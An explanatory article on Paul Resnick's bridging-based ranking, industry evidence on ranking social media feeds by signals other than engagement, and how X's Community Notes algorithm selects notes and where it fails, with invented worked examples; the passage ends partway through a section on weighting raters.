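# Paul Resnick on bridging-based ranking and quality signals beyond engagement

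## What does Resnick propose instead of ranking by engagement?

Paul Resnick is a professor at the University of Michigan School of Information and one of the inventors of recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, videos or products a website shows to each user. Social media platforms mostly tune that software for engagement, meaning users' clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Resnick thinks platforms may be able to do better by looking for items that appeal to people who often disagree. This is usually called bridging-based ranking, a term for any ranking that rewards content likely to increase understanding or trust across a social divide.

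Resnick began his career working on recommender systems. On his website he calls GroupLens, a project from 1992 to 1994, the first academic paper on the subject, though he also gives parallel efforts from those years some credit for what followed. He then studied how strangers come to trust each other on sites like eBay, and later worked on the Iffy Quotient, a running measure of how much attention unreliable news sites received on Facebook and Twitter. He became director of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility in December 2018, according to his curriculum vitae (Resnick, 2024). He spent the 2024–25 academic year as a visiting scholar at Harvard, where the Berkman Klein Center described his subject as ways, including bridging algorithms, to reduce affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political party and toward the other one.

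### How a feed ranks by engagement

A feed has far more items available than slots to put them in. For each candidate item, the software estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the platform has chosen, adds up the results, and sorts:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

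Suppose a town is arguing about rent control, and a platform ranks two posts for a user by expected engagement. The first attacks landlords, and the second calmly describes what rent control did in a neighboring city. Say a like counts 1 and a comment counts 5, whether the comment is furious or grateful (all numbers here are invented). If the user has a 5% chance of liking the first post and a 10% chance of commenting on it, it scores 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55. If the user has a 20% chance of liking the second post and a 2% chance of commenting on it, it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. The platform puts the attack on top, even though the user is four times as likely to like the other post.

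Few real systems rank by engagement alone. Ovadya (2022) points out in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that mature platforms mix many signals, so "engagement-based" is a loose label for rankings in which predicted engagement weighs heavily. The choice of engagement measure still matters a good deal. In 2012, YouTube switched its main business metric from the number of views to the time spent watching. Both measure engagement, but the change gave creators a reason to make longer videos.

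### Three ways to choose among four posts

The same town can show how bridging differs from two older ideas that Resnick worked on, GroupLens and a 2009 algorithm named Sidelines. Eight residents have voted on four posts, and there is room to show two of the posts.

| Post | Approvals from 5 supporters of rent control | Approvals from 3 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A: attack on landlords | 5 | 0 |
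| B: another attack on landlords | 5 | 0 |
| C: attack on rent control | 0 | 3 |
| D: what happened in the neighboring city | 2 | 2 |

GroupLens, a collaborative filtering method, predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people who have rated things similarly in the past. A newcomer whose past ratings resemble those of the five supporters will get A and B, since all five approved of both. A newcomer who resembles the opponents will get C, then D. If the system measures similarity by correlation, it can give a negative weight to someone who reliably disagrees with you, so that their dislike of a post raises its predicted appeal to you. This makes sense for predicting your taste, but it is nearly the reverse of bridging.

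*Sidelines* (Munson, Zhou and Resnick, 2009) deals with the set of items as a whole. If an aggregator takes the posts with the most votes, it picks A and B, and the three opponents find nothing they voted for. To correct this, the *Sidelines* algorithm temporarily ignores the people who voted for an item after selecting it. Once it has picked A, it sets aside A's five supporters. C has three of the remaining votes and D has two, so C gets the second slot. The researchers tested this on votes from the news site Digg and links from a panel of political blogs. Compared with picking the most popular items, it included more voters and alienated fewer. On the blog links, where the researchers knew the political preferences, it represented the different camps more proportionally. In an online experiment, Munson and colleagues also found that readers were more likely to come across something that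 challenged their views.

The town now has a balanced pair of attacks. Nobody on either side has approved of anything from the other.

Bridging judges each post separately, by a stricter standard. In its most common form, diverse approval, a post ranks higher if people who normally disagree both approve of it. One simple rule scores a post by its approval rate on the side that likes it less. A, B and C all score zero. D has the approval of 40% of the supporters and 67% of the opponents, so it scores 40% and comes first, although A and B each have more votes in total. A working system would usually have to infer who normally disagrees from past behavior, because users aren't labeled by side.

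Diverse approval is only a stand-in for the understanding and trust that bridging is meant to produce. A photograph of the ducks on the town pond would probably outrank all four posts, but people would learn nothing about rent from it. Whether the rule finds common ground on the quarrel itself or only agreeable posts about something else depends on which posts it can choose from and what else goes into the score.

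### Where the term comes from

The term "bridging-based ranking" comes from Aviv Ovadya, who was earlier the founding chief technologist of the Michigan center that Resnick directs. Ovadya's 2022 paper, written at Harvard's Belfer Center, is mainly about incentives. Attention brings money and power, so a ranking system determines what sort of politician or journalist prospers, as well as what people read. If conflict draws attention and the ranking gives more attention to whatever already draws it, people who want an audience have a reason to produce conflict. Ovadya wants ranking to reward people who bridge divides instead.

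He also considers two popular alternatives and finds both inadequate. A chronological feed, which shows the newest items first, rewards whoever posts most. Letting users choose their own ranking algorithm gives them more control but does little to change what producers gain from division, since many users may keep choosing feeds that reward it. A fair objection to bridging is that a platform that promotes agreement is steering what people see. Ovadya answers that every ranking does this, including a chronological one, and that the affected public should therefore have a say in what a platform rewards. This answers the charge that bridging is uniquely manipulative, but it leaves open which divides a platform should bridge, and a system needs some model of the divides before it can score anything.

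In the paper, Ovadya cites evidence that pushing posts "from the other side" at people to change their minds can increase polarization, and he distinguishes bridging from this practice. In his illustration, a post from outside the green party reaches the top of a green party member's feed because members of both parties have already liked it.

### The argument of April 2025

Resnick gave the clearest public statement of his case in spring 2025, around an interview on the podcast Outrage Overload. In the episode, *Reducing Online Outrage*, Beckemeyer asked whether platforms could redesign their algorithms to reduce outrage instead of amplifying it. *Can algorithms bring us closer together?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes an answer only a few sentences long, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others.

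Resnick starts by conceding that "the outrageous stuff is engaging." He does not say that users secretly hate what they click on, or that platforms have misread their own data. This is the safest step in his argument. Ovadya cites research in which moral-emotional language and attacks on the other political camp both increased engagement. Scholars disagree about how far recommender systems cause division in society at large, but this step requires only that outrage holds attention.

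Next he says that outrage "might not be the only thing that engages us". Taken literally, this is almost certainly true, but it is too weak a claim to persuade a platform to change. In the rent control example, the sober post also engages people, but it loses because it engages them less. A company would have a commercial reason to change only if bridging content came reasonably close to outrage in engagement, or made up the loss in retention, meaning how regularly users choose to come back. Ovadya thinks some forms of engagement could fall in the short run and then recover as the product becomes more pleasant and meaningful to use. That is a conjecture, and a manager whose pay depends on this quarter's numbers may not want to test it.

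Resnick imagines a hypothetical algorithm that could find the "pearls of wisdom someone I don't agree with has", along with things such a person sees and he does not. Diverse approval, the obvious candidate, does not quite fit this description. An opponent's insight may be something that nobody on the reader's side has seen yet, and a rule that waits for approval from both sides will be slow to find it. The rule works best once a few people on each side have seen the item and approved it.

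In the last step, readers would engage with these pearls, and "not in quite such a negative way," though Resnick presents this only as "the hope." He returns to the point with what he calls the civic broccoli idea, where broccoli is what people ought to consume but would rather not. He asks whether connecting across ideological differences could "be ice cream instead of broccoli."

### Is it ice cream?

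Munson and Resnick (2010), in *Presenting Diverse Political Opinions*, studied how satisfied readers were with collections of political opinion items that varied in how many items supported or challenged the reader's views. They then tested whether highlighting the items a reader would agree with, or putting those items first, would make readers more satisfied with a less agreeable collection.

Some readers sought diverse views, while others were averse to challenge. The presentation techniques did not make opposing views more palatable to the challenge-averse readers. Highlighting seemed to make their satisfaction with mostly agreeable collections more extreme, without raising it overall, and putting the agreeable items first appeared to lower their satisfaction.

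This is a problem for the simplest form of the hope. Some people already enjoy disagreement, or nearly do, but a platform also has to serve challenge-averse readers, and they may be the ones it would be most useful for a bridging feed to reach. A single setting for everyone seems unlikely to work well. Still, the study does not refute Resnick's last step. It varied whether items agreed with the reader, and a challenging item could be as crude as post C because nobody had screened the items for approval on both sides. Challenge-averse readers may dislike being attacked more than they dislike being informed by someone who votes differently. The 2010 results cannot separate the two, and the case for bridging largely depends on the difference. The study also measured satisfaction with one collection, which is different from whether readers return to an app.

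Other work from Resnick's group gives the hope modest support. In 2021, Siqi Wu and Resnick studied cross-partisan discussion on YouTube, using 134 million comments by 9.3 million users on 274,241 political videos. They found that people did talk across partisan lines, but conservatives talked to liberals far more than the reverse. A comment counts as engagement, however, and may be an insult. A paper that Resnick wrote with Ashwin Rajadesingan and Ceren Budak the same year is more encouraging. It found plenty of political discussion in Reddit forums devoted to other subjects, and found it less toxic there. People may be more pleasant to each other about politics when they have come to talk about something else. That fits the idea that the setting and manner of an encounter matter, and that disagreement is not unpleasant in itself.

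Resnick has also worked on games, which can be designed to be fun, whereas how fun a feed is depends on what people post. In 2023 he and several colleagues published *GuesSync!*, a casual online game intended to reduce affective polarization. His team also built a quiz game in which students predict how many of their peers agree with them. It is part of an online module that Michigan required of all incoming undergraduates starting in fall 2025, and Resnick calls the game the innovative part he is proudest of.

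### What he leaves open

The ice cream question is the largest one Resnick has raised, though he posed it only as a question. Resnick, Garrett and colleagues (2013) had earlier organized a conference panel on filter bubbles, the worry that personalized software shuts people in with their own opinions. The panel included a related issue, "openness to the diversity we actually encounter", as a separate topic. An algorithm can show readers a good argument from an opponent, but it is much less clear that it can make them receptive to it. So far, research on selecting items is much more advanced than research on what readers do with them.

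It is also unclear how outsiders would know whether such a system works. At Harvard, Resnick was studying the effectiveness of Community Notes, the X feature that adds a note with context to a misleading post when contributors with different points of view rate the note as helpful. X publishes the code and the votes, which is unusual. But in the Berkman Klein Center's *Reboot Rebuild Reimagine* (2026), Resnick calls raw transparency "only a first step to public accountability" because the files are of little use to anyone but computer scientists. He built a public website, the Community Notes Monitor, to make them readable.

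Complete success for Community Notes would still not answer the ice cream question, because a note succeeds if it corrects a reader, even one who would have preferred not to be corrected. People have to want to open a feed, so the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a six-month experiment with whole feeds that Resnick co-authored, tests his hope more directly.

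## What did the 2024 industry review find about signals other than engagement?

Platforms had been testing alternatives to engagement for years before Resnick's 2025 interview, but they published few of the results. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reported what people inside the companies had learned and cited public evidence where they could find it. Their review is relevant to the commercial gap in Resnick's argument because it covers what happened to the platforms' own metrics when they ranked by signals other than engagement.

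The organizers drafted 20 propositions, then revised them with the other participants in one eight-hour workshop. The 18 people there came from seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. The discussion was off the record, as co-author Jonathan Stray explained in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, so many claims are attributed to an unnamed platform. The public evidence comes from academic papers, company posts, news reports and internal Facebook documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Facebook appears often below partly because of that leak, and leaked slides seldom have enough detail for outsiders to check the analysis.

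Four of the ten authors worked at LinkedIn or Pinterest, and the lead author had worked at Meta and Twitter, according to Cunningham's curriculum vitae. They know about experiments that outsiders never see, but they may also be more inclined than outsiders to believe that better content is good for business.

A journal version, *Ranking by Engagement and Non-Engagement Signals*, appeared in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences* in 2025 with an eleventh author, Sanjay Kairam. Resnick is not an author of either version. The journal version keeps the main experiments; Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues cite it in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026) for the Facebook and YouTube quality tests described below.

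### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | What it records | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality metric | A score given to an item regardless of who views it | A clickbait or spam score | Someone has to decide what quality is |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" | Few people answer |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about their overall experience or attitudes | Whether they met bullying in the past week | Broad attitudes barely move |
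| User control | A setting that changes what the user sees later | "See less like this" | Few people touch it |

Quality scores can come from paid raters, software trained on raters' labels, or fixed rules. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice."

A platform can add any of these signals to the engagement formula as an extra term with its own weight:

score = predicted engagement + (quality weight × quality score) + (survey weight × chance of a favorable answer) + …

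In the rent control example, the attack on landlords scored 0.55 on predicted engagement and the calm post about the neighboring city scored 0.30. Suppose a quality model gives the attack 0.2 out of 1 and the calm post 0.8 (these numbers are also invented). With a quality weight of 0.5, the attack gets 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65 and the calm post gets 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, so the calm post now ranks first. It ranks first at any quality weight above about 0.42, which is the engagement gap of 0.25 divided by the quality gap of 0.6.

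A platform can get the same reversal by removing an engagement signal. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. If the town's platform drops the comment term, only the likes remain, and the calm post wins by 0.20 to 0.05 without a quality score. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked civic and health content differently.

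Real ranking formulas often have hundreds of terms, and Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to choose weights that maximize retention. Experiments can test only a few combinations. Ordinary usage data is more plentiful but misleading, since people with more free time both engage more and come back more.

### Why platforms don't simply switch engagement off

When Facebook and Instagram gave some users semi-chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. An earlier Facebook test showed a fall of only 3% after 10 days, but the decline was continuing when the test ended. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

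These figures measure time spent and viewing, and the evidence on retention itself comes mostly from what platforms reported in private. The figures also don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the comparison group in each case had the platform's full ranking, including its quality terms. Some of the loss may come from removing those terms. The experiments also changed only the readers' feeds. If everyone had a chronological feed, people would post differently too.

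In the same experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This complicates the idea that engagement ranking fills feeds with bad content and that chronology cleans them up. But Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged, hostile posts about out-groups, compared with a chronological feed, and that users said these posts made them feel worse. The results are compatible because a ranking can demote unreliable sources and still promote hostility if its quality terms measure reliability but not hostility.

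### Does quality pay for itself?

Workshop participants often found that low-quality items attracted more engagement, especially in politics and health. Adding a quality term to a platform's ranking formula would therefore reduce engagement at first. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this loss is often temporary, and they give figures from two experiments.

Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms than everyone else's. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. The one-month figure comes from a leaked document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen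 above that of a comparison group. This account comes from a YouTube executive quoted in a business book.

Both results lend some support to Resnick's argument, but they concern a different kind of content. In the Facebook test, the terms that mattered most penalized clickbait and "adsfarm" pages, which exist to show advertising. People may tire of being tricked into clicking without tiring of attacks on the other party. Neither test shows what would happen if a feed demoted partisan attacks that its readers enjoyed.

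Most early losses also do not seem to turn into gains. Sigerson and colleagues, four of whom also wrote the 2024 review, drew on a later workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants largely agreed that effects seldom change sign between the short and the long run, and that published examples make reversals look more common than they are. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Participants named changes to quality signals as one of the few exceptions. Facebook saw a similar reversal when it sent people fewer, more relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

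Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. Participants said that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily active users. A manager who runs a standard test of a quality term may therefore see its downside but end the test before the benefit appears. Ravi Iyer, a co-author of the review who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for an uncertain improvement in two years.

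### Asking people what they thought of a post

A platform can use an item-level survey to find out whether someone who commented on a post liked it. The platform asks a random sample of users, trains a model on their answers, and uses it to predict what every other user would say about every other post. Random sampling matters because a small minority of users produces most of the likes and comments.

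Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. The practice is less common elsewhere, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls it "far from pervasive." One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for around 4% of the variation in answers. Predictions this rough can still improve a feed on average across billions of choices, but they will misjudge many individual posts. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied between subjects, such as cats and politics.

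Rough predictions of survey answers have had measurable effects. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12%.

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the results. Participants often got different results from asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Cunningham and colleagues say that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion, and former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. A survey chosen this way is still informative, but it shows less user support for the demotion than it appears to.

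Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. But the review identified no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys helps retention, which was the largest gap in its commercial case.

In a later study, *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this." They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Adding the answers to a model that predicted who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" or to a question about whether it matched the user's interests did not significantly improve the model's accuracy.

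The team then trained a model to predict the answer for any user and video. If the predicted chance of a favorable answer was above 76%, the video's score got a fixed bonus. If it was below 38%, the score got a penalty that grew as the chance fell. Between those thresholds, the system left the score alone. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (with a 95% margin of error of 0.026), or about three extra sessions for every 10,000. Reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. The paper labels its changes both as percentages and as percentage points.

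The gain in retention was tiny and only just statistically significant. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish longer-run value to users. The drop in complaints is more impressive, and it came with no loss of engagement. Still, they chose a question about the company's goal, and people may correctly predict that they will return for more of something they would rather watch less of.

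The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou found a gain of about the same size by asking users a plainer question, whether they were satisfied with a video, and feeding the answers into its ranking model (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). Over seven days, a retention metric rose by about 0.04% and watch time by about 0.5%. Kuaishou showed the survey on roughly 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of those users responded, so it got less than one answer per 10,000 views. The test compared the old ranking model with one that had both the survey data and new components for learning from it, so the surveys may not account for the whole gain.

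User controls provide even sparser data on most platforms, where no more than a few percent of people use them. An exception is the small X that removes a post from the feed, which is easy to press and always visible. When Facebook used such feedback in ranking, answers on whether posts were worth the user's time improved by 3.3%, and what the company called viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

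### Broad attitudes hardly move

The review's findings are discouraging for Resnick's larger aim of reducing affective polarization. Ranking changes usually shifted broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A standard deviation is the typical spread of a measure across people, and a shift of 0.05 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

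Facebook found little effect even with samples of that size. In 2018 it surveyed 100,000 people about its shift toward "meaningful social interactions," a large change in what the feed rewarded. It found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Narrower experiences were easier to change. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of unfavorable comparison with others fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change.

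Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that ranking has no effect on society. Experiments on individual readers don't change the incentives of politicians and publishers, and publishers say they respond to ranking. Ovadya cares most about how ranking affects these groups, which is also the effect these experiments are least able to detect. Later experiments, including Resnick's own, address whether a feed designed to reduce hostility can do better.

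### Engagement from both sides

The review treats bridging as a kind of quality metric. Several platforms had measured how diverse an item's audience was, and the common view was that more diverse engagement tended to go with higher quality.

The clearest public evidence from a feed company is a leaked 2020 Facebook study of comments. It found that content which engaged a politically diverse audience "tends to have much higher quality" than content which engaged a politically uniform one. The signs of quality included less engagement with bullying comments and more "affiliative, helpful, and respectful language." Facebook was already ranking comments by several signals before the study. *Making Public Comments More Meaningful* (Facebook, 2019) lists likes and replies, surveys about the comments people wanted to see, and measures against engagement bait.

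Facebook's result is encouraging for Resnick because it concerns political difference and ordinary conversation. But it is an association, and diverse engagement is a looser standard than diverse approval. If all three opponents of rent control replied furiously to the attack on landlords, the post would have engaged both camps, and a platform that rewarded it for that would be promoting a fight. The result suggests that such cases were not typical among the comments Facebook studied, but they might become typical once people learned that replies from the other side brought more attention.

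One safeguard is to treat approval and disapproval differently. Facebook found in 2022 that negative reactions from a diverse set of users, totaled for each posting account, were a good indicator of low-quality content. Using them improved answers to a survey question about quality by more than 2%. In the town, complaints about a post would count against it more if they came from both supporters and opponents than if they came only from opponents.

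The review's other public example is Birdwatch, the forerunner of Community Notes. Twitter avoided the problem there by counting ratings of helpfulness instead of replies.

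## How does Community Notes count votes, and how well does it work?

Community Notes is the best-known working system based on diverse approval. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021 and kept it after becoming X. Contributors write and rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes the public sees. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since started similar programs (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*).

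Resnick's Community Notes Monitor provides data on the system's scope and speed, and his tutorial uses the actual votes on any note to explain the algorithm, according to *Paul Resnick*, a profile by MIDAS, Michigan's data science institute. The Center for Social Media Responsibility no longer updates the Monitor, whose archive runs from January 2021 to May 2026.

### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

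A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The core model treats each rating as a sum, plus some random noise:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note intercept + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The leniency term accounts for raters who mark almost everything as helpful. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note intercept is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

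The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone. It starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the predicted ratings are as close as possible to the real ones. Two people who keep approving the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers, and two who keep disagreeing end up with numbers of opposite sign. The signs have no fixed political meaning, because reversing all of them would leave every prediction unchanged.

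This technique, matrix factorization, is standard in recommender systems. A shopping site would use the viewpoint term to predict what you will like, while Community Notes estimates it in order to exclude it from a note's score.

A single axis is a crude description of anyone's politics, but it may be a reasonable one for this purpose. Goyal and colleagues note that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes in the US Congress. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested whether the axis works outside the United States. They combined 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings with separate estimates of users' ideology in 13 countries, and found that the algorithm picks up the main political divide in each country.

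### A worked example

Suppose contributors have proposed two notes on misleading posts about rent control. For simplicity, assume the overall average and everyone's leniency are zero, and that raters on one side have a viewpoint of +1 and those on the other have −1.

| | Helpful ratings, side +1 | Helpful ratings, side −1 | Raw approval | Intercept | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
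| Note B | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model has to fit an average rating of 0.8 on one side and 0.6 on the other:

intercept + slant = 0.8
intercept − slant = 0.6

Adding the two equations gives an intercept of 0.7, which leaves a slant of 0.1. For note B the averages are 1 and 0, so the intercept and the slant are both 0.5. B wins the raw vote, but A has the higher intercept. In this simple case the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, so B's intercept would still be 0.5 if 2,000 people on its own side approved of it instead of 20.

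The standard threshold in X's published rules is an intercept of 0.40, with at least five ratings, though further checks can hold back a note that passes. Both notes clear the 0.40 threshold here only because the example set the overall average to zero. If the average were 0.2, the same votes would give A an intercept of 0.5 and B an intercept of 0.3, and X would show only A. B has the highest intercept a note can get when one side rejects it unanimously, so with these settings either side can block any note by voting together against it.

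### Why the model penalizes the intercept

In practice, a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes, and a new note may have ratings from only one side. Suppose five raters with a viewpoint of +1 all call a note helpful and nobody else has rated it. An intercept of 1 and a slant of 0 would fit these votes perfectly, but so would an intercept of 0 and a slant of 1. It is therefore impossible to tell from these votes whether the note is good or merely partisan.

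To choose between such explanations, the model adds a penalty for large values. X's published settings penalize intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoints and slants. Among the perfect fits in this example, the one with the smallest penalty has an intercept of about 0.17 and a slant of about 0.83. With equal penalties, both would be 0.5. The heavier penalty on intercepts therefore makes the model attribute more of the ratings to viewpoint and less to the note itself.

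The penalty also pulls a note's intercept toward zero, most strongly when the note has few ratings. In the simplified formula that Goyal and colleagues give, the intercept is the sum of the viewpoint-adjusted ratings divided by the number of ratings plus a constant. With an invented constant of 2, note A's ten ratings give it an intercept of 7/12, or 0.58, instead of 0.7. A hundred ratings in the same proportions would give it 70/102, or 0.69.

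The model also pulls its estimate of a new rater's viewpoint toward zero until the rater has cast enough votes. This is a weakness, because a partisan who has just joined looks like a neutral rater, the kind whose approval counts most.

### What notes do to a post

In the original evaluation of Birdwatch, from 2022, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter randomly assigned survey participants to see posts with or without notes, and also measured behavior on the platform. Notes selected by the algorithm did better on the main survey measures than notes chosen by simpler crowd methods, and people who saw them on Twitter were less likely to reshare the post. Twitter said at the time that people who saw a note were 20–40% less likely to agree with the substance of a misleading tweet, and 15–35% less likely to like or retweet it. These results came from Twitter's study of its own product during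 a small American pilot.

A later study, published in *PNAS* in 2025, used outside researchers' data on about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note. Because the researchers could not assign notes at random, they compared each post that received a public note with a "synthetic control," a weighted blend of posts without public notes that matched its engagement until the note appeared. The difference in engagement afterward is the note's estimated effect. Reposts fell by about 46%, likes by 44% and views by 14%.

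Over the whole life of a post, the effect was much smaller, at about 12% fewer reposts, 13% fewer likes and 6% fewer views, mostly because notes appear late. If a note prevents 46% of later reposts but only 12% of all reposts, then roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when it appeared. The estimates assume that the blended posts are a fair guide to what would have happened without a note. Still, because the posts were matched on earlier engagement, this is considerably stronger evidence than a plain comparison of posts with and without notes.

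The University of Rochester also describes research that found people were 32% more likely to delete their posts when the attached notes were public than when only contributors could see them.

Community Notes appear to be mostly accurate on at least one subject, COVID-19. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of 205 such notes to be accurate. It also reports that note writers often rely on professional fact-checkers, news media and Wikipedia, so the crowd is partly passing on other people's work.

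### Most notes never appear

Community Notes had more than a million contributors by mid-2025, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The Social Media Lab at Toronto Metropolitan University, which runs a dashboard called NoteTracker, estimates that X publishes about one in ten of their notes.

That is not a failure rate, because several notes may compete to correct the same post, and some notes are wrong or needless. Still, it means volunteers spend a great deal of effort on each correction that readers see. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that human-written notes took 908 ratings for every successful correction, compared with 304 for AI-written notes.

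The median time to a verdict was about six hours for both kinds. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, reported a median lag of more than 15 hours. Studies measure the delay from different points and cover different periods, so the two figures don't show that the system has become faster. Either delay is long for a post that gets most of its attention on the first day.

Writing notes is becoming less of a bottleneck. In 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that eight AI bots were writing half of X's notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) found that X ran the six AI writers dominating the program. Extra notes are useful only if raters get to them and agree on them, and in politics agreement is the harder of the two.

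### When one side won't agree

The main objection to Community Notes is that it selects notes for approval from both sides rather than for truth. Both sides could approve a false note, though the COVID-19 results suggest this is uncommon. The more serious problem is that one side may refuse to approve a true note.

A clear example came after the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, when posts on X claimed that a batch of 24,000 ballots contained no votes for Spencer Pratt, the leading conservative candidate. The Associated Press's automated feed had loaded some candidates' totals sixty seconds before Pratt's, and someone took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. The county's records were public, and the US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, called the claim false.

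In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta examined 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the rumor, and X showed none of them. NoteTracker, which separates notes with too few ratings from notes on which raters are deadlocked, classified nearly all of these as deadlocked. Resnick's Monitor had stopped updating by then, so its archive does not cover the episode.

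DiResta reads this as a partisan veto. That is the most likely explanation, though we can't tell from a note's status alone why people voted against it. Some raters may have thought a fifth note on the same post was unnecessary. Raters also come from the people who saw the post, who may not be a balanced group. But it is hard to explain all 29 posts in these ways, particularly when the evidence was so easy to check.

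One case can't show how often this happens, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's larger study suggests that it is a regular consequence of the design. They concluded that the system fails, by design, to moderate the most polarizing content. They also found that the algorithm identifies each country's main divide well, which makes it good at holding back notes that split raters along that divide. Those notes tend to concern the most contested posts.

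The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported on NewsGuard's analysis of false claims about the American midterm elections. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the claims it examined and that only 13 posts carried a correction. Election rumors are an unusually hard subject, so this figure shouldn't be used to judge the system's performance on scams or fake images, where DiResta thinks it works very well.

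### The case for requiring both sides

Defenders can reply that a correction does little good if the people who need it dismiss it. The team behind the system considered this problem from the start. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, the X executive who runs the product, recalls showing people mock-ups of notes on posts about Covid, Nancy Pelosi and Donald Trump. Some participants said they generally liked the person who had posted but appreciated a note saying the post might be inaccurate. It mattered to them that the notes came from the community.

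Later research supports this. Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that people in both political camps trust displayed notes more than labels written by a platform. Despite the Los Angeles case, DiResta still supports the concept and thinks a crowdsourced correction can have a legitimacy that professional fact-checking may lack. But now that X's own bots write so many of the notes, that legitimacy must depend mainly on the people who rate them.

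A second argument is that requiring cross-party approval stops one side from taking over the system. In the worked example, adding thousands of supporters did not help note B. A simple majority vote would give control to whichever side recruited more raters, and the losing side could accuse a panel of experts of bias.

A camp that cannot publish a note by itself can still suppress one. In June 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review described a note that lost its "helpful" status after a channel asked its followers to vote it down. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign was responsible, but one side's votes can lower a note's intercept enough to make such a campaign worth trying. If all five raters on the second side had rejected note A, its intercept would have dropped from 0.7 to 0.4, before any deduction for the overall average.

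So the reply is a good reason for X to trust the notes it shows, but a much weaker reason to show nothing when the notes deadlock. In Los Angeles, a plain link to the county's results might not have persuaded committed believers, but many of the 25 million views presumably came from people with no settled opinion. DiResta favors using Community Notes alongside professional fact-checking, which at least has a way to settle claims that can be checked against the public record.

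### Giving careful raters more weight

Another approach is to get more information out of the votes. The standard model adjusts for each rater's viewpoint and leniency, but otherwise treats all raters as equally good judges. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose past votes have tracked quality.

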